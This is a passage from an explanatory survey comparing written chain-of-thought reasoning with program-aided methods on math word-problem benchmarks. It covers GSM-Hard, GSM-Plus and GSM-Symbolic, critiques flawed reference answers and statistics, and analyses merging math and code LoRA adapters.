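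The two methods also fail on different problems. Saparkhan and colleagues give the example of a question about bus times, where a written solution might miscalculate 53 − 35 and a program might use division where it needs the remainder. When they sampled 40 answers per problem, half in words and half as programs, the best way of combining them averaged 85.7 percent accuracy, compared with 84.6 for 40 written answers and 82.9 for 40 programs. So adding programs can improve accuracy even for models that do better with written reasoning.

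Small models can still be too weak at code for programs to help. Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters solved 35.6 percent of the MATH problems with chain of thought and 19.2 percent with programs. Saparkhan and colleagues then had the model turn written solutions into programs, kept the 2,790 that gave the right answer, and used them to train a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights that leaves the original model unchanged. Accuracy with programs rose to 32.4 percent, while a similar adapter trained on written solutions raised chain-of-thought accuracy only to 36.4 percent. This is better evidence than the text-davinci comparison that weak coding limits accuracy with programs, because the underlying model stayed the same and training on written solutions to the same kind of problem hardly helped.

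### Code over several turns

Zhang, Colas and colleagues (2025), in *Code-enabled language models can outperform reasoning models on diverse tasks*, let models alternate between writing and running code for up to ten turns, a method known as tool-integrated reasoning. They compared four ordinary chat models with four related reasoning models, pairing DeepSeek V3 with DeepSeek R1, for example. Reasoning models are trained by reinforcement learning to write long chains of reasoning before they answer.

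Zhang and colleagues also gave the chat models two worked examples that the models had written themselves. Each model first attempted five training problems several times. The researchers then tried its better solutions to each problem as examples for the other four, and kept the ones that helped most. This did not change the model's weights, and it cost less than $25 per model for all tasks.

Their eight tasks ranged from fixing typos to logic puzzles. The table shows mean scores for the four models on the three formal tasks, and the average over all eight. In Countdown, the model has to combine the numbers from 1 to 10 with basic arithmetic to reach a target. AIME is a difficult American high-school math competition. In zebra puzzles, the model has to work out who owns what from a list of clues.

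| Task | Chain of thought | Code, no examples | Code, two examples | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 39.7 | 31.3 | 89.5 | 81.6 |
| AIME | 35.0 | 47.9 | 48.8 | 71.8 |
| Zebra puzzles | 51.2 | 54.5 | 72.7 | 72.8 |
| All eight tasks | 46.6 | 48.3 | 66.5 | 61.9 |

When prompted to write code and given examples, all the chat models except Qwen 3 did better on average than their reasoning counterparts, using 10 to 81 percent fewer tokens. Without examples, prompting the four models to write code did little to improve the average and hurt performance on Countdown, even though that task is well suited to a search program. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model may be unable to write a good program even when one exists.

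To test whether the examples alone could explain the gain, two of the models were also given equally well-chosen examples of written reasoning. On Countdown, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 38.9 with written reasoning and 98.9 with code. The gap was smaller on AIME, 32.9 against 43.5.

AIME is the task closest to a math word problem, and code did not make up for long reasoning on it. Code raised the chat models' average by about 14 points, but the reasoning models still scored 23 points higher. Qwen 3 was the only chat model that kept up, rising from 58.8 percent in words to 74.1 percent with code and examples, close to its reasoning version's 75.3 percent. It also had by far the best score in words among the chat models, so code may have helped it because it already interpreted more of the problems correctly.

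### Where programs still help

Programs keep a large advantage when the arithmetic is heavy and the model cannot reason at length. Liu and Ran (2026), in *Improved Accuracy Scaling with Problem Complexity in LLM Arithmetic Reasoning*, built word problems from random arithmetic expressions to control the number of digits and operations separately. In one experiment they trained two LoRA adapters for Qwen3-8B on the same 1,353 GSM8K questions, one with written solutions and the other with Python programs. On 500 new problems with six-digit numbers, the model solved 38.4 percent in words and 95.0 percent in Python. Between problems with two operations and problems with six, accuracy fell from 69 to 11 percent in words and from 100 to 87 percent in Python.

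All 500 Python programs ran, so the 25 wrong answers came from programs that computed the wrong thing, not from invalid code.

Liu and Ran did most of their other tests in Lean, a programming language best known for checking mathematical proofs. They gave two newer models one example each and turned off the models' long internal reasoning. Qwen3.5-27B solved 91 percent of problems with three-digit numbers in words and 96 percent in Lean, but with six-digit numbers it solved 46 percent in words and 98 percent in Lean. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was much better at arithmetic, and solved 88 percent of the six-digit problems in words and 98 percent in Lean. A model that reasons at length could check its own multiplication, so these gaps might well be smaller in normal use.

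Unlike the 2022 papers, Liu and Ran also report how many programs ran. The table gives percentages on the 500 six-digit problems for three sizes of Qwen3, each with one example in the prompt and no extra training.

| Model | Chain of thought | Lean | Lean programs that ran | Accuracy on programs that ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 11.0 | 26.2 | 72.6 | 36.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 25.2 | 67.4 | 97.0 | 69.5 |
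| Qwen3-8B | 39.6 | 94.2 | 99.6 | 94.6 |

The smallest model did better in Lean than in words even though more than a quarter of its programs failed to run. If those programs had run and been right as often as the others, its accuracy would have risen from 26 to about 36 percent. The largest model scored 94 percent, so most of the gap between the two models comes from translating the story into the right calculation. Even unreliable code can improve accuracy on problems where a model almost never gets the arithmetic right in words.

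Failed programs matter more when written reasoning is already good. Liu and Ran tested the trained Qwen3-8B models on 300 direct calculation questions from DeepMind Mathematics, where they scored 85.7 percent with written reasoning and 80.7 percent with Lean. Of the Lean programs, 89.3 percent ran, and about 90 percent of those gave the right answer. If the failed programs had run and been right equally often, Lean would have scored almost five points higher than written reasoning.

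## Tests that change the numbers, names or details of a problem

Liu and Ran generated their problems from scratch. More often, researchers change one thing about an existing problem and compare a model's accuracy on the altered and original versions. If they only make a number larger, the model still has to set up the same calculation, so any loss of accuracy should come mainly from arithmetic, which an interpreter can do instead. If they add an irrelevant sentence, the arithmetic stays the same, and any loss comes from misreading the problem, which an interpreter cannot fix.

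Altered problems also make memorization less useful. *Towards more rigorous evaluations* points out that GSM8K has probably leaked into the training data of many models. A memorized answer to the bagel problem is wrong if Olivia starts with $37.

Some papers report the drop in accuracy in percentage points, and others report it as a share of the original accuracy. A fall from 20 to 10 percent is a drop of 10 points, or 50 percent of the original accuracy, so relative figures can make weak models look especially fragile.

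### GSM-Hard: one much larger number

The numbers in GSM8K are mostly small, and an earlier study found that half of them are whole numbers from 0 to 8. Gao and colleagues cite this finding as their reason for building GSM-Hard, in which they replaced one number in each test question with a random integer of up to seven digits. Changing the text was easy, but each of the 1,319 questions then needed a new reference answer, and calculating them all by hand would have been too much work.

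*PAL: Program-aided Language Models* used PAL to produce most of the answers to its altered problems. PAL had solved 71 percent of the original problems, and for each of these the researchers put the new number into PAL's program and ran it again. If Olivia has $15,687 instead of $23, the first line becomes `money_initial = 15687` and the program prints 15672. For the other 29 percent, they sampled new programs until one gave the right answer to the original question, and changed the number in that one. After 100 rounds, 50 problems were left, and they wrote those answers by hand.

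This procedure assumes that a program with the right answer to the original question is a correct program. Gao and colleagues checked 25 programs by hand and found no mistakes, but a sample that small could contain none even if one program in ten were wrong. The risk is probably higher for programs that came after dozens of failed attempts, since each attempt is another chance to match the right answer by luck. For example, the program that prices Kylar's 16 glasses in the wrong order still prints $64, but it would supply a wrong reference answer if the number of glasses were odd.

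The table shows Codex's accuracy on both sets.

| Method | GSM8K (%) | GSM-Hard (%) | Loss (points) | Loss (share of GSM8K accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 19.7 | 5.0 | 14.7 | 75% |
| Chain of thought | 65.6 | 23.1 | 42.5 | 65% |
| PAL | 72.0 | 61.2 | 10.8 | 15% |

The paper's text gives slightly different GSM-Hard scores, 20.1 for chain of thought and 61.5 for PAL, and another table gives 23.3 for chain of thought. PAL leads by about 40 points in every version. Using large numbers in the chain-of-thought examples as well raised the chain-of-thought score only from 23.3 to 23.8.

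Large numbers could hurt written answers by making the arithmetic harder or by confusing the model about what to calculate. To find out which, Gao and colleagues compared 25 pairs of written solutions, one to the original question and one to its GSM-Hard version. The reasoning was nearly identical in 16 pairs, and they concluded that the main failure was arithmetic. They seem to have judged similarity loosely. In one pair that they marked as identical, the question asks what a pair of contact lenses costs if Pete buys two boxes at 10 percent off. The solution to the original question ignores the discount, while the GSM-Hard solution applies it but counts the price of only one box.

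Arithmetic is a less likely cause of PAL's own 10.8-point loss, since Python multiplies seven-digit numbers exactly. PAL's programs supplied the reference answers for most of the problems it had solved with the original numbers. If Codex had written the same programs with the new numbers, PAL would have scored about 72 percent again, so the larger number must have changed the program on roughly one problem in ten. Other researchers have also found that large numbers can impair both a model's reasoning and its arithmetic.

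### Impossible quantities and wrong reference answers

Some GSM-Hard questions no longer make sense. In the original version of one, a bumper car rink has 75 cars, 12 of them red. It has two fewer green cars than red and three times as many blue cars as green, and the rest are yellow. GSM-Hard changes the 12 to 9,318,738 but leaves the total at 75, which makes the expected answer −46,593,607 yellow cars. When reasoning in words, Codex set the problem up as before but made an arithmetic error and answered −55,828,829. A model that replied that the question was impossible would also have been marked wrong.

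Other questions no longer match their reference answers. In one original question, James runs 3 sprints 3 times a week, at 60 meters each. The GSM-Hard version changes both 3s to 1,793,815, which makes the correct answer about 193 trillion meters. But only one of them was changed in the program that computes the reference answer, so it still multiplies by 3 days and gives 322,886,700 meters. A model that answers the question as written gets no credit.

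GSM-Hard may also contain mistakes from GSM8K. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) used a statistical method to flag suspicious test questions, and found that reasoning errors in GSM8K reappear unchanged in benchmarks derived from it. It does not single out GSM-Hard, but the way Gao and colleagues chose programs would tend to preserve such errors, because when the GSM8K answer is wrong, a correct program never matches it and sampling continues until a faulty program does.

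Using PAL to generate the reference answers also gives programs a small advantage over written solutions. When a question is ambiguous, for example about whether to round a result, the reference answer follows the choice made in a Codex program. These problems are far too small to explain a gap of almost 40 points. But they could hide or create a gap of two or three points between similar models, which matters because researchers also use GSM-Hard for finer comparisons, such as between ways of merging LoRA adapters.

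### GSM-Plus: eight ways to alter a question

*GSM-Plus* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2024) changes each GSM8K test question in eight separate ways, which gives 10,552 new questions. One of the changes is to use a larger number. GPT-4 wrote the first drafts, and human annotators corrected 19 percent of them. The table shows the changes to the problem about Janet's ducks. In the original, she gets 16 eggs a day, eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each.

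| Change | Janet's problem |
|---|---|
| New numbers of the same length | 20 eggs, five eaten, six for baking, $3 each |
| More digits | 1,600 eggs, 400 for baking |
| Decimals or fractions | the price becomes $2.50 |
| Extra step | she also uses two eggs for a hair mask |
| Reversed question | she makes $18 a day, so what does an egg cost? |
| New wording | same facts in different sentences |
| Irrelevant detail | she feeds two eggs to her parrot, but a neighbor replaces them |
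| Missing fact | the number of eggs laid is left out |

The models lost little accuracy when the numbers were simply replaced with others or the wording changed. They did much worse when questions were reversed or had extra steps or irrelevant details, and most of them almost never noticed a missing fact. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 93.3 percent on GSM8K to 85.6 percent on the altered questions, and GPT-3.5's fell from 73.6 to 61.2 percent.

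Li and colleagues compared models that answer by writing programs with models that answer in words. The table shows five of these models, each with 13 billion parameters and extra training on math problems. Each loss is a percentage of the model's GSM8K accuracy. The paper's text does not give the gaps.

| Model | Answers in | Numbers changed | Irrelevant detail added | All eight changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
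| MAmmoTH-Coder | programs | 11.8 | | 32.3 |
| MAmmoTH | programs | | 40.6 | 34.6 |
| SEGO | programs | | 43.9 | 32.0 |
| Abel | words | 14.0 | 31.8 | 32.0 |
| MetaMath | words | | 39.4 | 31.4 |

Li and colleagues conclude that models that write programs lose less accuracy than models that reason in words when a problem's numbers change, but more when irrelevant details are added. The evidence is thin, because the claim about numbers rests on a 2.2-point difference between one pair of models, and MetaMath did hardly better than MAmmoTH on irrelevant details. The models also had different training data, which may matter as much as the form of the answer. Over all eight changes, the two groups lost about the same. The paper also reports losses of 23.2 percent for MAmmoTH-Coder and 16.1 percent for Abel on changes other than numbers. These are probably averages over several kinds of change,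 since Abel lost 31.8 percent on irrelevant details alone.

In one problem, Jack has $100 and Sophia gives him a fifth of her $100, so he ends up with $120. Li and colleagues added that Sophia had just spent $30 of her remaining money on a book, which does not change the answer. MAmmoTH-13B wrote a program that stores 100, 1/5 and 30 in variables, then subtracts 1/5 and 30 from 100 and prints 69.8. The program takes the price of Sophia's book out of Jack's money, and it subtracts the fifth as 20 cents instead of adding $20. Li and colleagues explain that the model turned every number in the question into a variable, whether or not it was relevant. The usual style of these programs may encourage this error, because they begin by listing the quantities in the story, and a named quantity is easy to use later.

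Even a change of number format can lead to a formalization error. In another example, Paul has 52 marbles, gets 28 more and loses a quarter of his total. When the question gave the fraction as 1/4, SEGO-13B wrote `marbles -= marbles * (1/4)`, which correctly leaves 60. When the question gave it as 0.25, the model wrote `marbles -= 0.25`, which leaves 79.75.

Programs are also a poor way to report that a fact is missing. When a question gave Mike's score in the first half of a ping pong session and said only that he scored more in the second, ToRA-13B, which mixes code and words, wrote `first_half_points * 2` and got a total of 12. To score these questions, Li and colleagues searched each response for phrases such as "does not provide", "cannot determine" and "none". If the search ignored capitalization, it would have counted a function with no `return` line as correct, because its result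 is `None`.

Li and colleagues also tried four kinds of prompt on 120 of the original questions and their 960 variations. Prompts that asked for programs did worst overall with GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2-70B, and chain-of-thought examples with many steps did best. They did not investigate why models failed, so it is unclear how many of the programs crashed.

### GSM-Symbolic: fifty versions of the same question

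*GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, turns 100 GSM8K questions into templates by replacing their names and numbers with variables. In one template, someone has three kinds of toys for a young relative and buys a tube of bouncy balls, which brings the total to a given number. The question is how many balls were in the tube. There are between 5 and 100 of each kind of toy, between 100 and 500 toys in total, and between 85 and 200 balls in the tube. The parts must add up to the total, which rules out impossible quantities like the negative cars in GSM-Hard. Fifty versions of each template make 5,000 questions.

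Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models and found that accuracy generally fell on the new versions of the problems. They took this as a sign that the models matched patterns instead of reasoning. They also made versions with one clause removed, with one or two clauses added, and with a clause that sounds relevant but is not. The irrelevant clauses reduced accuracy by up to 65 percent.

This last result may depend on whether the clauses were irrelevant. The original questions with irrelevant clauses are not public, so *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* had Claude Opus 4.6 write new ones and tested 2026 models on them. Two AI auditors then removed every question whose extra clause could affect the answer. On the remaining questions, the drop in accuracy was indistinguishable from zero. However, the auditors disagreed with each other, and one kept only 12 percent of the questions and the other 36 percent.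 With so few questions left, a small drop would be hard to detect.

### How many models really got worse

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 models from the GSM-Symbolic study, all with downloadable weights and between 2 and 27 billion parameters. They argue that the original study drew its conclusion without the right statistics. A model's score on the original questions is based on 100 questions, so one more correct answer raises it by one percentage point. The 5,000 altered questions are not independent, because a model that fails one version of a hard question tends to fail the others.

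To allow for this, they fitted the following equation for each model:

log-odds of a correct answer = b₀ + b₁ × variant + u

In the equation, variant is 0 for an original question and 1 for an altered one, and u adjusts separately for the difficulty of each template. A negative b₁ means that altering a question makes a correct answer less likely. Refitting the equation on 2,000 random resamples of the templates showed how much b₁ could vary by chance.

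Altering the questions had a statistically significant effect on 8 of the 20 models. After a correction for the higher risk of false positives when testing 20 models, the effect remained significant only for phi-2, a small Microsoft model whose score fell from 60.0 to 39.7 percent. However, 19 of the 20 models scored lower on the altered questions, and the average drop across all 20 was about five points. A test with 100 original questions can easily miss a drop of that size in a single model. But all the models were tested on the same 100 originals, so they would all show a drop if those questions happened to be a little easier than the new versions or more common in training data.

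Długosz and colleagues found that the new versions contain larger numbers than the originals, which is one reason they may be harder. Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported no significant increase. Długosz and colleagues measured number size by adding up the base-10 logarithms of all whole numbers written as digits in a question. The bagel problem scores log 23 + log 3, or about 1.8, because "five" is written as a word. With the original prompt, a higher total was associated with lower accuracy in four of the eight models that had shown a significant drop. After they controlled for the total, four of the eight drops were no longer significant.

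They then tested those eight models with two prompts that asked for a Python function instead of a written answer. The simple version uses descriptive names and a short comment before each calculation. The structured version adds headings for what is given, what to find and the solution. With either prompt, larger numbers no longer had a significant effect on accuracy. The table compares the original written prompt with the simple code prompt. The last two columns cover the altered questions, and accuracy on valid programs is calculated from the other figures.

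| Model | Words, originals (%) | Words, altered (%) | Programs, originals (%) | Programs, altered (%) | Invalid-code rate (%) | Accuracy on valid programs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-2 | 60.0 | 39.7 | 63.0 | 66.6 | 0.8 | 67.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 87.0 | 79.4 | 81.0 | 76.6 | 0.5 | 77.0 |
| gemma-2b | 19.0 | 12.0 | 14.0 | 13.4 | 9.5 | 14.8 |
| gemma-2-9b | 69.0 | 61.1 | 68.0 | 65.8 | 1.7 | 66.9 |
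| Mathstral-7B | 82.0 | 75.1 | 75.0 | 78.9 | 1.4 | 80.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 55.0 | 47.4 | 48.0 | 55.1 | 5.4 | 58.2 |
| gemma-7b-it | 31.0 | 22.8 | 47.0 | 40.6 | 7.3 | 43.8 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 36.0 | 27.5 | 41.0 | 43.4 | 6.5 | 46.4 |

Five of the eight models did better answering in words than writing programs on the original questions, but seven did better with programs on the altered ones. Part of this switch probably comes from selection, because Długosz and colleagues chose these models for their large drops when answering in words, and a drop that is partly bad luck tends to shrink on a second test. Selection is less likely to explain the result for phi-2, which also lost 17 points on the altered questions when a differently worded prompt asked for written answers. Its programs were about as accurate on the altered questions as on the originals, so its weakness in words was mostly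 arithmetic.

The wording of the prompt greatly affects some models' accuracy. Llama-3-8B solved 47.4 percent of the altered questions with the original written prompt but only 16.6 percent with reworded examples, and it often gave no answer. Using programs instead of words could therefore raise its score by eight points or nearly forty, depending on the written prompt.

Długosz and colleagues also sorted the failed programs into ten classes, including a missing function, a syntax error, an undefined name, division by zero, a function that returns nothing, and code with a forbidden command such as `eval`. Most of the failures were undefined names, syntax errors and functions that returned nothing. Two failures fit none of the specific classes. In one, gemma-2b kept writing zeros until the number was too large for Python to handle, and in the other, Mistral-7B-Instruct's program looked up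 an entry it had never created.

Programs that failed to run explain only a small part of the wrong answers. The weakest model, gemma-2b, had the most invalid code, but about 77 percent of its programs for the altered questions ran and gave a wrong answer. If its failed programs had run and been right as often as the others, its accuracy would have risen by only 1.4 points. The largest gain by this calculation is 3.2 points, for gemma-7b-it.

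### A current model in words and in code

The models in that comparison are small and date from 2024 or earlier. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (Kutakh, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's cheaper models, on 1,000 questions from GSM-Symbolic, each paired with its original. The model answered every question in three ways: with chain of thought, with PAL, and with step-by-step coding, in which it writes code for one step and sees the result before writing the next. Each prompt had the same eight example problems. Besides accuracy, Kutakh counted the problems where the model solved the original but not the altered version, and those where it solved the altered version but not the original.

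| Method | Originals (%) | Altered (%) | Drop (points) | Broke | Only the altered version solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 97.9 | 96.6 | 1.3 | 18 | 5 |
| PAL | 97.2 | 95.5 | 1.7 | 31 | 14 |
| Step-by-step coding | 96.4 | 95.0 | 1.4 | 25 | 11 |

Kutakh expected PAL to be the most robust, but it had the largest drop. However, the drops differ by at most four problems in 1,000, and a chi-square test on the counts of broken, newly solved and unchanged problems was not significant (p = .096). This test treats the three methods as if each had answered different questions. As Kutakh acknowledges, they all answered the same ones, and a paired test could detect smaller differences. The 1,000 questions also come from only 100 templates, so each original appears about ten times. The test treats these repeats as separate evidence, which can overstate the significance of a difference.

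A single template can therefore change the results a lot. In one question, Allan has 40 cannolis and twice as much corn, and buys 60 more cannolis "and 40 fewer corns than the number of cannolis". The quoted phrase could mean 40 fewer than the 60 he buys or 40 fewer than the 100 he then has. On the altered versions, PAL and step-by-step coding each failed 9 times out of 11, while chain of thought failed twice. This one ambiguous question could account for about half of the 13 extra problems that broke with PAL.

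All three methods failed every time on a question about a flower bed 111 feet long. Pat's flowers grow 12 inches wide, she leaves 1.5 feet between plants, she already has 17, and new ones cost $6 each. The reference answer is $342, and the model gave about $162. Kutakh suggests that the model misunderstood the problem, but later says the question may be at fault. The reference answer gives each plant 1.5 feet in total, so 74 plants fit. If each plant takes up its own foot of width as well as the gap, only 44 fit, and Pat needs 27 more, which cost $162. The model's reading fits the wording at least as well. If this question came up about ten times, it could account for nearly half of the 21 originals that chain of thought got wrong.

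Iteration did not correct a wrong setup either. In another question, Mike writes letters to three pen pals, and the correct answer is three hours a week. Step-by-step coding gave six hours on all eight copies of the original, while the other two methods were always right. Each step ran without error, so nothing in the interpreter's output prompted the model to change the setup.

GSM-Symbolic was public before Claude Haiku 4.5's training cutoff, so its training data may include the altered questions too. Kutakh notes that this would favor chain of thought, because a memorized answer is easier to repeat in words than in a program.

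### When offloading arithmetic still matters

An interpreter can only correct answers that a model would have got wrong through arithmetic errors. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 96.6 percent of the altered questions by reasoning in words, so programs could have added at most 3.4 points, and some of the remaining questions have doubtful reference answers. Codex got more than three quarters of GSM-Hard wrong when reasoning in words, and PAL recovered about half of those problems. Programs made little difference on GSM-Symbolic because its numbers are mostly small enough for a current model to handle in words.

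Programs are still worth using when the numbers are long, as in Liu and Ran's six-digit problems, or when the model is small. Phi-2 gained 27 points from Python even on GSM-Symbolic's much shorter numbers. For a model that already calculates well, setting up the problem correctly matters more. An interpreter won't fix a program that wrongly subtracts the price of Sophia's book from Jack's money.

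## Merging separately trained math and coding skills

Solving a word problem by writing a program takes both math and coding, so one could train a model in each skill separately and then combine the results. Researchers call this skill composition. Two studies have tested it on GSM-Hard, with one LoRA adapter trained on math problems and another on general programming. One of the studies also counted invalid programs, which makes it possible to estimate what each skill contributes.

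### How to add two adapters

The weights of a neural network form large tables of numbers, or matrices. A LoRA adapter, short for low-rank adaptation, adds a correction to an original matrix W₀:

W = W₀ + ΔW, where ΔW = BAᵀ

B and A each have d rows and r columns, where r, called the rank, is much smaller than d. Multiplying one by the transpose of the other gives a d × d matrix. If d is 4,096 and r is 32, W₀ contains about 16.8 million numbers and the adapter about 262,000, or 1.6 percent as many.

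Because each adapter is a correction, two of them can go on top of the same model. If B₁A₁ᵀ comes from training on math and B₂A₂ᵀ from training on code, the merged matrix is

W = W₀ + α₁B₁A₁ᵀ + α₂B₂A₂ᵀ

The coefficients α₁ and α₂ weight the two adapters. Setting both to 1 gives their sum, and setting both to 0.5 gives their average.

Some methods add the adapters' small matrices before multiplying them, which gives (α₁B₁ + α₂B₂)(α₁A₁ + α₂A₂)ᵀ. The expanded product contains the two trained corrections plus two cross-terms that training did not produce, B₁A₂ᵀ and B₂A₁ᵀ, which each combine a matrix from the math adapter with one from the code adapter.

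Adding the finished corrections avoids cross-terms, but the corrections can still interfere with each other. If the math adapter raises a weight by 0.3 and the code adapter lowers it by 0.2, the sum raises it by 0.1, which may suit neither skill. The TIES merging method drops the smallest changes and then, where the remaining changes to a weight have opposite signs, keeps only those in the stronger direction, which in this example is the 0.3 increase. DARE, another method, deletes changes at random and scales up the rest.

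### LoRA Soups

In *LoRA Soups*, Prabhakar, Li and colleagues (2024) merged math and code adapters for Llama-7B, an early open model from Meta. They trained the math adapter on MetaMathQA, an enlarged version of GSM8K, and the code adapter on Code Alpaca, a fairly small set of general programming exercises.

Solving GSM-Hard problems by writing programs suits this test because each adapter supplies a skill the other lacks. In one problem, Grandma Jones cuts each of 5 apple pies into 425,558 pieces, and 14 pieces are left after the guests eat. The math adapter should help the model see that it has to multiply and then subtract, and the code adapter should help it write those steps as a Python function. The math adapter alone solved 55 percent of GSM8K but only 14.18 percent of GSM-Hard.

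*LoRA Soups* introduces a merging method called CAT, for learnable concatenation. Prabhakar and colleagues froze both adapters and trained only the merging coefficients, two for each layer of the network, on a small sample of the math and code data that included no GSM-Hard problems. They also trained a single adapter on both datasets together, with twice the rank so that it had as many parameters as the two separate adapters combined.

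| Model | GSM-Hard accuracy (%) | Multiple of the base model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.91 | 1.00 |
| Code adapter | 8.04 | 1.36 |
| Math adapter | 14.18 | 2.40 |
| One adapter trained on both datasets | 18.8 | 3.18 |
| Learned merge (CAT) | 21.11 | 3.57 |

The learned merge did best, averaging 21.63 ± 1.07 percent over three runs with different random seeds. TIES and DARE did worse than joint training, as did merging in earlier work on other tasks. Fixing every coefficient at 0.5 gave lower accuracy than learning them.

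The merged models wrote code more than 99 percent of the time. The jointly trained model sometimes did not, even with eight PAL examples in its prompt, and this might explain its lower score. If it had failed to write code for 11 percent of the problems and otherwise matched the learned merge, it would have scored 18.8 percent. Prabhakar and colleagues do not report how often it failed to write code. They also limited every answer to 200 tokens, which may have cut off some longer programs.

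It is also unclear whether the math adapter answered in words or by writing programs. Prabhakar and colleagues list it with a PAL prompt, but they cite its 14.18 percent accuracy as evidence that the model needs something like a calculator, which suggests that it did the arithmetic itself. If it often answered in words, part of the gain from 14.18 to 21.11 percent came from switching to programs. The number of examples in the prompt is also unclear, because the main text mentions eight and an appendix mentions one for the merged and jointly trained models.

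### Is the gain "super-linear"?

Prabhakar and colleagues describe the improvement as super-linear. Compared with the base model, the code adapter raised accuracy by 36 percent, the math adapter by 140 percent, and the learned merge by 257 percent, well above the 176 percent sum of the first two gains.

When a task needs both math and coding skills, improving both should raise accuracy by more than the sum of the separate gains. Accuracy is the share of programs that are valid times the accuracy on those programs. Suppose a model writes valid programs for half the problems and gets a fifth of those right, for an accuracy of 10 percent. Making every program valid through better coding would raise accuracy to 20 percent, as would doubling the accuracy on valid programs through better math. Adding the two gains predicts 30 percent, but a model with both improvements would solve 40 percent, even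 though neither skill has improved the other.

For *LoRA Soups*, multiplying gives 5.91 percent × 1.36 × 2.40, or about 19.3 percent. The learned merge scored 1.8 points higher, which is about 24 more problems. Chance could explain this difference, because the base model solved only about 78 problems, and solving eight more or fewer would have moved the prediction by about two points.

Prabhakar and colleagues also argue that the merged model solved problems that neither adapter could solve alone. The math adapter's accuracy was about 8 percentage points higher than the base model's, and the code adapter's was about 2 points higher. Together, the two adapters therefore solved at most 10 points more than the base model, or about 16 percent of the problems. The merged model solved 21 percent, so at least 5 points must come from combining the skills. This argument assumes, as they acknowledge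 in a footnote, that each adapter still solves every problem the base model solved.

If that assumption is wrong, 5 percent is no longer a minimum. The code adapter solved 8.04 percent of the problems and the math adapter 14.18 percent, so with no overlap they would cover 22.22 percent, more than the merged model's 21.11 percent. But to cover everything the merged model solved, they could have at most 1.11 percent of the problems in common, or about 15. That is almost exactly the overlap to expect if the adapters succeeded independently (8.04 percent of 14.18 percent is 1.14 percent). The real overlap is probably much larger, since problems that are easy for one adapter tend to be easy for the other. The merged model therefore very likely solved some problems that neither adapter could, although the published scores don't prove it. Comparing the three lists of solved problems would settle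 the question.

### Separating math from code

Su, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Tensorized Clustered LoRA Merging for Multi-Task Interference*, repeated the experiment with a different merging method and counted the invalid programs. Their method stacks the adapters' corrections into one three-dimensional block of numbers, or tensor, and approximates the block as a sum of simple pieces:

ΔWᵢ ≈ Σᵣ aᵢᵣ (bᵣ ⊗ cᵣ)

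Each piece bᵣ ⊗ cᵣ is a matrix built from two vectors. The adapters share these pieces, and aᵢᵣ sets how much adapter i uses piece r. The merged adapter is the sum of the approximated corrections. If the approximation were exact, this would be the plain sum of the two adapters, so any advantage over plain addition must come from what the approximation leaves out or from how strongly the model applies the result.

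The first two columns in the table come from Su and colleagues. They label the invalid-code figures as percentages in their caption, but numbers such as 524 can only be counts. The last two columns are based on the assumption that the test used all 1,319 GSM-Hard problems. Several of the accuracy figures support this, since 11.75, 7.96 and 15.69 percent are 155, 105 and 207 problems out of 1,319. A few others, including the base model's, do not match a whole number. Uniform merging averages the adapters, and TSV merging keeps only the strongest components of each one.

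| Model | Accuracy (%) | Invalid programs | Invalid-code rate (%) | Accuracy on valid programs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4.30 | 524 | 39.7 | 7.1 |
| Math adapter | 11.75 | 562 | 42.6 | 20.5 |
| Code adapter | 7.96 | 159 | 12.1 | 9.1 |
| One adapter trained on both datasets | 13.49 | 413 | 31.3 | 19.6 |
| Uniform merge | 12.96 | 217 | 16.5 | 15.5 |
| TIES | 10.60 | 223 | 16.9 | 12.8 |
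| TSV merge | 13.49 | 224 | 17.0 | 16.2 |
| Tensor-based merge | 15.69 | 201 | 15.2 | 18.5 |

The math adapter almost tripled the base model's accuracy on valid programs but produced slightly more invalid code. The code adapter cut invalid programs by 70 percent but improved accuracy on valid ones by only two points. The math adapter may have written valid programs mainly for the easier problems. Even so, it solved 50 more problems than the code adapter while writing 403 fewer valid programs, so it must have been much better at setting up the problems.

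A model that combined the code adapter's share of valid programs with the math adapter's accuracy on them would score 87.9 percent × 20.5 percent, or about 18 percent. The tensor-based merge came fairly close, at 15.7 percent. It kept about nine tenths of the math adapter's accuracy on valid programs, and its invalid-code rate was only three percentage points higher than the code adapter's. The uniform merge produced nearly as much valid code but lost about a quarter of the math adapter's accuracy.

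The jointly trained adapter failed to produce a valid program for almost a third of the problems, though its valid programs were right slightly more often than those of the tensor-based merge. If all of both models' programs had been valid and right as often as the ones that ran, the jointly trained adapter would have scored 19.6 percent and the merge 18.5. So merging did better in this experiment because the merged model wrote valid code more often. This fits Prabhakar and colleagues' observation that their jointly trained model did not always write code.

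Su and colleagues also varied the number of pieces in the approximation. Increasing it from 5 to 20 raised accuracy from about 12 to 15 percent and reduced the number of invalid programs from about 340 to 200. The share of valid programs rose from 74 to 85 percent, and accuracy on them rose from about 16 to 18 percent. A little more than half of the overall improvement came from the increase in valid programs.

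The super-linear gain did not reappear. Adding the two adapters' gains to the base model's accuracy gives 15.4 percent, and multiplying them gives 21.8 percent. The tensor-based merge, at 15.69 percent, barely exceeded the sum, and every other merge fell below it. The two studies used different adapter settings, and Su and colleagues did not test CAT, so CAT may merge better.

Making every program valid would raise the best merge's accuracy only from 15.7 to 18.5 percent, assuming the repaired programs were right as often as the others. That merge answered 207 problems correctly, wrote valid programs with wrong answers for about 911, and wrote invalid programs for 201.

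These figures come from small models that solve few GSM-Hard problems, and some of GSM-Hard's reference answers are wrong. Su and colleagues do not define "invalid" in the main text, so the count could include written answers with no program as well as programs that crash. This ambiguity matters most for the math adapter, which may have been able to write Python but answered in words by default. They also did not repair any invalid programs, so it is unknown how many contained the right calculation.

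### Merging whole models

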